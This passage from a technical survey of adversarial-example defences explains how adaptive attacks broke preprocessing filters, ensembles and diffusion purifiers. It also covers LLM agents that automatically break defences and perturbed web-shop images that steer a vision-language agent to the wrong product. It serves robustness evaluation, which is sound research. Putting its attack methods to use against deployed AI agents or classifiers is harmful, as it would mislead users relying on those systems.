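Carlini and colleagues warn that giving a defence an exponentially larger set of random choices may not make an EOT attack exponentially harder, because a perturbation that works for a moderate number of draws often works for new ones too. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) describes adaptive attacks that defeated all three random preprocessing defences it tested, including the cropping and rescaling of Guo's group and a randomised form of feature squeezing.

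*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) made random defences deterministic. None of the defences in the study became less robust, so any robustness they had didn't come from randomness. Randomness did make them harder to evaluate.

Randomness in the defence can also help an attacker who can try again. Suppose a perturbed image fools the defence on 10% of random draws. A test with one draw per image would count the defence as successful 90% of the time, but an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting the wrong label at least once. A deterministic defence would give the same answer every time, so an attacker who failed once would have to find a different image.

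### Combining weak defences

Xu, Evans and Qi designed their feature-squeezing detector to combine weak filters into a stronger defence. It rejects an image if filtering changes the classifier's predictions too much. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues attacked the detector's two main filters separately and then together.

The attackers searched for the smallest perturbation that still fooled the classifier after the image was filtered. Rounding pixel values gives no useful gradient, so they ran an ordinary attack, rounded the image after every step, and kept any version that was still misclassified. They also restarted from many random points. They built the median filter into the network and computed gradients through both.

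The attacks succeeded on every image in the sample. The table gives the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbations they needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| System | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 by 3 on MNIST, 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

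The median filter did not increase the perturbation that an attacker needed. A wider 5-by-5 filter cut the required perturbation on MNIST by more than half, to 0.612. Rounding helped more, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker still needed a perturbation of only 0.945, which is a typical change of about 4/255 per pixel value.

The perturbations that beat the combined detector on CIFAR-10 were smaller than those that beat rounding alone. But an image that evades the detector must get similar predictions with and without rounding, so it will nearly always fool the rounded classifier too. The attack on rounding must therefore have missed smaller perturbations, and its figure overstates the protection rounding gives. On average, the detector also scored the attacked images as less suspicious than ordinary photographs (0.168 against 0.225).

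He and colleagues then combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently, and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the combination increased the perturbation an attacker needed only from 0.11 to 0.18. The detectors had overlapping weaknesses. Images made to evade one of the two stronger detectors also evaded the weakest more than 90% of the time and the other stronger one about half the time.

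### Defences built to resist BPDA and EOT

After the two attacks became public, some researchers tried to design transformations that would defeat them. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) reasoned that the identity works as a stand-in only if $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so they looked for transformations that change the pixels a lot without changing the label. One of their defences combines a form of compression with a random distortion that drops some pixels and moves others. They report that attackers with a budget of 8/255 succeeded less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA and EOT.

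This evidence is weaker than it appears because the group tested only targeted attacks, which must produce one particular label, and assumed the defence would handle other attacks the same way. A system can resist targeted attacks and still often give some other wrong label.

An attacker can also use a better approximation than the identity. For a given random draw, dropping and moving pixels is a linear operation, so the attacker can differentiate through it exactly and use the identity only for the compression step. An attacker who simulates the defence makes the draws and therefore knows them, so randomness does not prevent better approximations, contrary to what Qiu's group expected.

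In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) add a strong perturbation to each image before classifying it. The perturbation, up to 51/255 per pixel value, fools a small external network, and the classifier is trained on images perturbed in this way. The perturbation comes from several steps of PGD with a random start, and differentiating through these steps is difficult.

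BPDA broke the defence when the defence used one or two steps, but hardly ever succeeded against more than four. Xiao and Zheng explain that errors in BPDA's approximation build up from step to step. But if the extra steps protect the system by spoiling the attacker's approximation, they are the same kind of obstruction that failed in other defences. Training on strongly perturbed images may also have given the classifier some real robustness, and we can't tell from BPDA's failure how much each effect contributed. In both studies, the designers ran the attacks themselves.

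### Sabre

The pattern continued with frequency filters. Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Like a low-pass filter, Sabre filters an image's frequency spectrum, but it adapts the filtering to each input and then reconstructs the image.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. The evaluation had used BPDA, which approximates gradients, although Sabre's filter was differentiable and needed no approximation. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

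Diallo and Patras responded by adding a component that their paper had not described. This version contained another bug, and Carlini broke the defence by changing one more line of code. Diallo and Patras then changed the defence again, and Carlini broke it a third time by disabling one line during the attack. Sabre's reported robustness had come from errors in the test, which expert reviewers at a selective conference had not caught.

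### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a defence that seemed to pass several of the usual checks. Its design draws on the small, constant movements of the human eye. The system shrinks a CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies again, and gives them to the network together with a full-size copy. Shrinking removes high frequencies, so the network receives several low-pass filtered versions of the image. The system also adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and changes its contrast and colour slightly.

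The network makes a prediction from several of its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car, earlier layers can still predict dog. They combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that one badly wrong layer can't determine the result.

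"Ensemble everything everywhere" reports accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. These figures were comparable with the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and better than those on CIFAR-100. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation turned the image into something a person could recognise as the target class. Robust networks often behave this way, so this seemed to be independent evidence that the gradients were meaningful.

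Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system with the official code and attacked it. They first plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, but much smoother when they held the random choices constant. They also tested the attack from the original evaluation by retraining the classifier's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The attack found the example only 60% of the time.

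Much of the difficulty in attacking the system came from CrossMax, which takes each class's score from one selected layer. The selection changes as the attacker alters the image, which makes the gradient a poor guide. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described the changing selection as an advantage because it forces the attacker to chase a moving target. Zhang's group computed perturbations on a copy of the system that averaged the layers, then used them against the original. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 test images, with each attack improving on the one above.

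| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the copy with averaging | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Using whichever of two attacks worked better on each image lowered accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the defence retained some robustness on CIFAR-100 but little or none on CIFAR-10. The re-evaluation started from 62% rather than 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger model that scored 72%.

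None of the attack methods was new. Even AutoAttack had overestimated the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 51 percentage points, because it wasn't designed for this kind of system. The recognisable perturbations were real but misleading, because robust networks tend to produce them but other networks can too.

The evaluators also made a serious mistake. The first version of their attack ran in several stages and reset the budget at each stage, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the allowed size. Fort discovered the error. For the corrected version, Zhang's group saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program. Reports that a defence has failed need this kind of check, just as reports that a defence works need adaptive attacks.

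Zhang and colleagues name only three approaches that have held up under repeated testing, and none is a deterministic filter. One is adversarial training. Another computes a proven lower limit on robustness and trains the network to raise it. The third, randomised smoothing, adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions, which also gives a guarantee. Smoothing transforms the input, but the classifier has to train on noisy images, and the guarantee doesn't depend on whether an attacker can find a useful gradient. Researchers are still developing new filters. In 2026, Stalder and colleagues proposed a preprocessor that combines noise with a bilateral filter, arguing that each makes the other more effective.

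### Automating the attacks

Breaking a defence used to take an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how many defences AI agents built on language models could break on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises and 37% of defences in their original research code. Claude Opus 4, the best single model the paper mentions, broke 30% of the defences in research code.

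An earlier version by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describes the test as having 24 exercises and 51 research implementations. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images. It succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the original level at a standard budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries one step of FGSM, and finally extends this to PGD.

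With the strongest model in that version, the agent got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, found a useful FGSM step for 13 and broke 11. Messy code stopped the agent more often than good defences did. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't contain. When the agent got code to run but couldn't make it differentiable, it was nearly always because a component had no obvious differentiable substitute.

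A defence that remains unbroken in this benchmark therefore can't be assumed to be robust. The models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is probably well below what an attacker could automate now. In the earlier version, an attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4. At that price, a defender can't count on attackers lacking the skill or patience to write an adaptive attack.

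### Images on web pages

AI agents that act on images of web pages give defenders a new reason to want a simple filter, because anyone who supplies a picture for a page could perturb it. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a mock web shop where an agent chooses one of five products. The attacker perturbs the photograph of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation budget is 64/255, eight times the usual one, so the changes are visible, but people could still identify the products.

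The unaware attacker had the agent's vision-language model but did not know about the defence. Even so, some of the perturbations were designed to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur. Against this attacker, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 pages with JPEG compression at quality 60. When the attacker knew about the compression and used BPDA, accuracy fell to 8.3%. Random noise was little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attacker used EOT. Purifiers based on diffusion models preserved more accuracy, although Lin and colleagues treat those figures as upper limits.

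Lin's group conclude that simple transformations appear robust mostly because the attacker doesn't know about them. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. The adaptive attack started from the unaware attacker's perturbation and optimised it for at least 60 more steps on the page under test, so the extra optimisation may explain some of the drop. The sample was also small, with 95% intervals of 28% to 52% before the adaptive attack and 2% to 17% after it. But the intervals don't overlap, and the result agrees with a decade of tests on ordinary classifiers.

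The group also cite an earlier attack on the same family of models. JPEG at quality 75 reduced its success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising through the compression raised it back to 53.3%. JPEG still seems to have made the attack less successful, but by much less than when the attack didn't account for compression.

### Can a defender rely on secrecy?

Real attackers often don't have the weights, the code and the exact settings, and secrecy can help the defender. A company that runs its classifier on its own servers, limits queries and changes its preprocessing from time to time will stop some attacks that would succeed against a downloadable model.

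How much a filter protects depends on what the defender keeps secret. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that a defender may withhold some details, but think a convincing claim should hold against an attacker who, at least, knows the network's architecture and training method and can submit queries. They also say image quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know the exact process. This is plausible, since the patch library is much harder to guess than a JPEG quality setting. An attacker could still build a similar library from public photographs and hope the perturbation transfers.

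Attackers can weaken simpler filters without knowing the defender's secret setting. Lin and colleagues tested this with questions about text in photographs, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a differentiable version of JPEG at quality 20, the model had 70.6% accuracy against a set of perturbations that included one built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation built for qualities from 10 to 95 lowered accuracy by 12 points, to 58.5%, although the attacker still didn't know which quality the defender used. JPEG still helped considerably, since the model had only 22.8% accuracy without a defence.

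Attackers can also query the system, as Guo, Frank and Weinberger did to get past JPEG and rounding, or use a transfer attack if they lack the weights. Even Qiu and colleagues, who wanted to defend obfuscated gradients, assumed that the attacker knew every detail of the defence except the random numbers.

Secrecy is a weak basis for a security claim mainly because nobody can say how long it will last. An employee may leak the settings, a company may ship the filter in a phone app, or an attacker may work it out from the system's answers. The accuracy figure that justified the system then no longer applies, and the defender may not notice. A test against an informed attacker can also be too optimistic if someone finds a better attack, but it stays valid if the settings leak. A defender who has only tested unaware attackers can still make an honest claim, such as "60% accuracy at 8/255 against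 attackers who don't know that we use JPEG". Anyone relying on the system can then judge whether attackers are likely to remain unaware of the filter.

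## Tests of generative models that clean the image first

Blur and JPEG compression apply the same rule to every image. A purifier rebuilds the image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. If the model has learned what fur or brickwork usually looks like, it can replace perturbed texture with plausible texture, whereas a blur would only remove the texture.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested two early purifiers in their 2018 case study. One of them, PixelDefend, uses a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Going through the image in order, PixelDefend replaces each value with the most probable one within a small range of the original. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The BPDA attack reduced this to 9%.

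Defense-GAN uses a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. It searches for the list whose image is closest to the input and classifies that image instead. On MNIST digits, the BPDA attack under an $\ell_2$ limit reduced its accuracy to 55%, making it the only one of the seven broken defences that was broken only partly. But the generator could produce digits that fooled the classifier, and a perfect search would have returned those digits unchanged. Some of the remaining accuracy came from the search being inexact.

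### How DiffPure works

Diffusion models produce much better images than these early generators. They start from pure noise and clean it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure. It starts partway through the process, from the image under suspicion:

1. Shrink the image $x_a$ slightly and add random noise $\epsilon$, up to a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise):
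$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon.$$
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each step the network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current image, and the purifier subtracts a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z$:
$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad c_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$
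3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Here $\beta_t$ sets how much noise each forward step adds, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the image's original power that remains at time $t$, and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of fresh noise. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, $\bar\alpha$ is then about 0.90, and the noise has a typical size of about 43/255 per pixel value, relative to the image. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation.

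The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become steadily harder to tell apart as noise increases, but so do cats and dogs. They also bound the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$:

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1 + \gamma\, C_2.$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The bound is smallest when the purifier adds no noise, and it never falls below the size of the perturbation. It gives a reason not to add too much noise, but it doesn't prove that purification removes any of the perturbation. In practice, accuracy on clean images falls steadily as $t^*$ rises, while accuracy under attack rises at first and then falls.

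### Which detail the noise destroys first

Random noise is equally strong at every frequency, but photographs are strong at low frequencies and weak at high ones. Fine detail therefore disappears under the noise first, and the model has to invent it again. The best linear denoiser shows what this does to a perturbation. If the image has power $S(k)$ at frequency $k$ and the noise has power $\sigma^2$, that denoiser multiplies the frequency by

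$$\frac{S(k)}{S(k)+\sigma^2}.$$

The denoiser keeps 99% of a wave's strength where the image is 100 times as powerful as the noise, but only 1% where the image has a hundredth of the noise's power. It keeps the same fraction of any perturbation there. It therefore acts as a low-pass filter whose passband depends on the image and on $t^*$. A diffusion model isn't linear, so it can keep a sharp edge that this formula would soften. But it should also keep slow variations, because most photographs contain them, and a smooth perturbation looks much like one.

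### Why DiffPure was hard to attack

On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, DiffPure had 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training. The attacker knew the whole system and tried to use its true gradients, unlike in most earlier tests of purifiers.

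*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three problems that make those gradients difficult to compute. First, backpropagation normally stores the result of every layer, which takes a lot of memory when a purifier runs a deep network a hundred times or more and so has thousands of layers. Second, the gradients can vanish or explode across that many layers. Third, the purifier adds fresh noise each time, so the gradients vary from run to run.

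BPDA avoids the first two problems by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, but this works badly for these purifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared purifiers' outputs with their inputs on a clean image. Blur and JPEG stayed close to the original, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. When attacked with BPDA, DiffPure appeared to keep 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 11 points more than when attacked with the gradients that Nie's group computed.

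Nie's group had dealt with the memory problem using the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation. The attacker finds the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction, without storing the intermediate steps. The gradient is exact only if the numerical solver is, and small errors can add up.

One of the group's own experiments suggested a problem. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, clean accuracy barely changed (from 89.0% to 90.8%), but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They thought the fresh noise gave real protection, but it may instead have mostly kept the attack from working properly.

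### What better attacks found

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with exact gradients from a shorter version of the purification process, which removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker then uses these gradients against the full process. Computing gradients through even 20 steps filled 40 gigabytes of memory, but a handful of steps were enough for the attack. Under the same PGD attack with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the shorter process. AutoAttack, the usual standard, was much weaker than PGD here and left accuracy at 63.6%.

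They also compared random and deterministic denoising with these gradients. At the noise level Nie's group had used, accuracy was 44.8% with random denoising and 37.2% with deterministic denoising. With twice as many noising steps, the deterministic version did very slightly better. Most of the 31-point advantage that Nie's group had measured for random denoising was therefore probably due to a failure of that group's attack.

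Kang's group computed gradients through the full process. Their method stores only the intermediate images and recomputes the denoising steps one at a time, working backwards, so memory use barely grows with the number of steps. They also added a second loss that pushes the images produced during denoising away from the images that had the same noise level when noise was being added. This gives the attack some guidance at every stage instead of only at the end.

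In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in earlier code for this kind of recomputation. In one, rounding made the software call the network at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. They also changed how they counted successful attacks. Nearly all earlier tests had purified each finished adversarial image only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had pointed out that this understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly.

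The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Test | Gradients | Image counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | one purification is correct | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | through a shorter process | one purification is correct | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | recomputed step by step | one purification is correct | 46.9% |
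| Kassis and colleagues | recomputed, with corrections | one purification is correct | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | recomputed, with corrections | most of ten are correct | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | recomputed, with corrections | all ten are correct | 17.2% |

Three groups with different methods arrived at 47% to 48%, so the original 70.6% was clearly too high. The 48.1% came from only ten attack steps, while the last two rows used up to 100 steps and a larger classifier. The 17.2% describes a system that purifies once and lets an attacker try ten times. The 39.5% describes one that purifies ten copies and takes a vote, which is a fairer measure of what the purifier can do. (This vote resembles the schemes that come with a proof of robustness, but has no guarantee.)

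Kang's extra loss did not change the 39.5% once Kassis's group corrected the gradients, so the original weakness was mostly in the gradients. The number of steps and draws also matters. *ADBM* (2024) criticises Lee and Kim's shortcut for not giving the full gradient, and a separate full-gradient test for using too few steps or draws.

On ImageNet at 4/255, Kang's group reduced DiffPure's accuracy with a ResNet-50 from 40.9% to 28.1%. Nie's group had reported 44.4% with a wider ResNet. For that network, Kassis's group measured 29.7% by majority vote over eight purifications and 12.1% when all eight had to be classified correctly.

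### Smooth perturbations

Kassis's group argue that an attacker with accurate gradients is attacking the diffusion model as well as the classifier. Purification is meant to move any input towards natural images, but the diffusion model is also a neural network, and a suitable perturbation can steer it towards an image of the wrong class.

They suspected that ordinary pixel attacks failed against the majority vote because the noise masks sharp changes to single pixels. They therefore built an attack from smoothing filters. Each pixel has its own weights for averaging its neighbours, and the attacker adjusts all the weights, together with a direct change to the pixels, to cause an error. The attack has a limit of 0.05 on LPIPS rather than an $\ell_\infty$ bound. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two images by comparing how a trained network responds to them.

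Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 2.7% to 3.1% on CIFAR-10 with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 0% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. Using an adversarially trained classifier after DiffPure didn't help; accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the attacker could change some pixels by much more than 8/255. But they fit the denoiser formula, which predicts that smooth changes are the hardest to remove.

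### Preserving the content

Several purifiers pull the result back towards the input so that they can add more noise without losing the object. GDMP does this at every denoising step. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.6% under BPDA but 24.1% with Lee and Kim's gradients. The same purifier without the pull had 38.4%, and a version that pulled harder on image structure had 6.9%. This makes sense, because pulling the result towards the input also pulls it towards the perturbation.

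MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so no pixel of the attacked image enters the process directly. MimicDiffusion reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The guide is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. The original evaluation omitted this step, which left its attack with almost no useful gradient. When Kassis and colleagues included it, they measured 25.8% accuracy by majority vote over 128 purifications, worse than DiffPure.

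Frequency-aware purifiers from 2025 preserve the input more selectively. They copy its low-frequency content as the diffusion model rebuilds the image and let the model generate the high frequencies, on the premise that perturbations do most of their damage there. This suits attacks like FGSM on small photographs. But smooth perturbations, which DiffPure already handled worst, are mostly low-frequency, so these purifiers can copy them into the rebuilt image.

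### Purifiers that search for a better image

Two purifiers from 2026 start from the input and improve it step by step, as an attacker would, but in the opposite direction. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, look for a nearby image that a denoiser would leave alone. They add noise to a candidate image $x$, denoise it, and measure how far the result is from $x$:

$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|x - D(x + \sigma\xi)\right\|_2^2,$$

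where $D$ is the denoiser and $\xi$ is random noise. For small $\sigma$, they show that a low $R$ favours places where images are more common than in the surroundings. The purifier searches for the lowest $R$ within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 from the input, and prefers flat regions, where errors in the denoiser matter less. It fixes its random numbers in advance, so an image always gets the same result. The group also trained the classifier on purified images.

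On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, PurSAMERE had 85.7% accuracy on clean images and 69.1% under a 20-step BPDA attack. Under a 200-step attack, tested on 1,000 images, its accuracy was 67.9%. The much lower figures for rival purifiers came from other papers.

Fixing the random numbers rules out repeated tries, but the only attack with full knowledge was BPDA with the identity, which computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing. This is a poor approximation, because the purifier can move a CIFAR-10 image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 3, while an 8/255 perturbation moves it by at most 1.74. BPDA overestimated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points. Hoang's group say that the clipping and repeated optimisation make their purifier hard to differentiate, but other researchers have computed gradients through similar loops, so an attacker could try this here.

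Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, address the compromise over $t^*$ by using two noise levels at once. Denoising from a high level gives a coarse image $u_c$, which contains less of the perturbation but may have lost the object's details. Denoising from a low level gives a fine image $u_f$, which has the details and more of the perturbation. The purifier moves the input towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

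When $\gamma = 1$, the target is the fine image. The best value against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 1.5, which moves the target past the fine image and exaggerates its details.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this purifier had 88.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT when the attack approximated the gradient with a single step, but 71.1% under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole loop. A hybrid version, which adds a model of perturbations learned from example attacks, had 87.5% accuracy in the same AutoAttack test. Both AutoAttack results used only 128 images, so the margin of error is about six to eight points.

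Another result suggests that the 88.3% is too high. The basic version's accuracy was only 69.2% under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Such a perturbation changes each pixel value by about 2/255 on average and would often nearly fit inside the 8/255 budget. The 8/255 attack should therefore have found at least a similar number of errors. DiffPure's results in Lee and Kim's tests follow this expected order, with 46.8% accuracy at 8/255 and 79.5% at the $\ell_2$ budget.

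The hybrid is harder to judge. It had 90.1% accuracy under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0%. But the hybrid's designers ran the attacks themselves, and used 64 images for that test. They also warn that leaving out parts of the gradient can make such purifiers look far more robust than they are. Other purifiers have lost much of their reported accuracy when those omissions were corrected, so an attack by another group would be more informative than a larger sample.

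### One perturbation, many purifiers

Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret protects a classifier. They used the images from the 2017 competition, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The attacker had access to the classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, and to a simple diffusion purifier that denoises in three steps. They ran 40 steps of PGD through that purifier, averaging over five draws, and then submitted the images to eight other purifiers. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image.

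The table gives the percentage of images that each system got wrong.

| Purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the simple purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| SSNI (2025) | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| DCDefense (2025) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
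| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |

The ordinary attack hardly affected most of the diffusion purifiers. The attack crafted through a different purifier succeeded against all of them, including two from 2025, more than half the time. It also succeeded more often against the blur and JPEG compression than against any diffusion purifier except SSNI, although the attacker had not accounted for the blur or the compression.

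Perturbations transferred poorly in the other direction. Those that the group computed through a mean filter succeeded against the mean filter every time but against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. A diffusion model removes most of what a blur removes and more, so a perturbation that survives the diffusion model usually survives the blur. An attacker who is unsure which defence is in use should therefore plan for the stronger kind.

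The attacker had the exact classifier, and the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work without it. But many systems use a public classifier, and for those systems, keeping the choice of purifier secret would add little protection.

### Comparison with adversarial training

Lee and Kim made the most careful comparison. They attacked nearly all the systems with PGD, adding EOT for the random ones. They also designed a stronger purifier that cleans each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. The table gives accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

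| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Adversarial training | DiffPure | Eight-round purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.0% (87.5%) | 46.8% (90.1%) | 55.8% (90.2%) |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 60.9% (94.2%) | 34.3% (97.9%) | 49.7% (95.6%) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 39.1% (63.9%) | 38.7% (71.5%) | 42.2% (70.7%) |

The purifiers were more accurate on clean images but less robust on the two sets of small images. The adversarially trained SVHN network was attacked with AutoAttack instead of PGD. On ImageNet the eight-round purifier was slightly more robust, but the purifiers there were tested with only 20 attack steps, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Kang's attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 28.1% on the same type of classifier, ten points lower than in this table, so the purifier's lead may well disappear under a stronger attack.

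Adversarial training has also improved since then. In 2024, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks reached roughly the 72% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan first reported for their ensemble. PurSAMERE and the basic version of TARO come close to this, but their tests may have overestimated them. The hybrid version of TARO is well above 72%, if further tests confirm its 87.5%.

For ImageNet, Wang's group attacked adversarially trained classifiers directly at 4/255. PGD fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32% of the images and a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, on 14%. An ordinary ResNet-50 behind a purifier failed on 58% to 96%, even though the attacker had used a different purifier. The attack on the adversarially trained classifiers ran for only ten steps, so their true failure rates are higher. The test also used only images that the systems had already classified correctly, which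 hides the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Even so, the gap is more striking because the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained classifiers and only partial access to the purified systems.

Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier can make it less robust. Nie's group had found that DiffPure improved such a classifier, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with better gradients. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, one adversarially trained classifier had 69.0% accuracy without a purifier, 58.2% with DiffPure-style purification at the usual noise level, and 53.0% with twice as many noising steps. The classifier had learned to handle perturbed images, but it received purified ones instead, and the attacker had another network to exploit.

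Purifiers may still have an advantage against unfamiliar attacks. In tests by Nie's group, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations had 49.0% accuracy under them but only 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the image. DiffPure had 55.0% accuracy under the bending attack without being trained against it. That figure is probably too high because the test used the adjoint gradients, but the true accuracy could be much lower and still exceed 4.8%.

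Adversarial training requires a lot of computation, but only during training, and the finished network classifies an image in a single pass. A purifier can use models that someone else has trained, but it needs extra computation for every image. DiffPure runs its diffusion network about 100 times per CIFAR-10 image if it takes every step of a 1,000-step schedule, and Nie's group considered it too slow for real-time use. The eight-round purifier takes 470 denoising steps per run, or 4,700 for all ten runs. PurSAMERE evaluates its network 1,856 times and computes gradients through it each time.

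## Proofs of robustness for noise followed by denoising

Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, as DiffPure showed when later attacks lowered its 70.6% on CIFAR-10. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction for a given image, so it also covers attacks not yet invented. Certificates are available from randomised smoothing, the noise-and-vote method that has held up under repeated testing. Adding a denoiser after the noise makes the vote more accurate.

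### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

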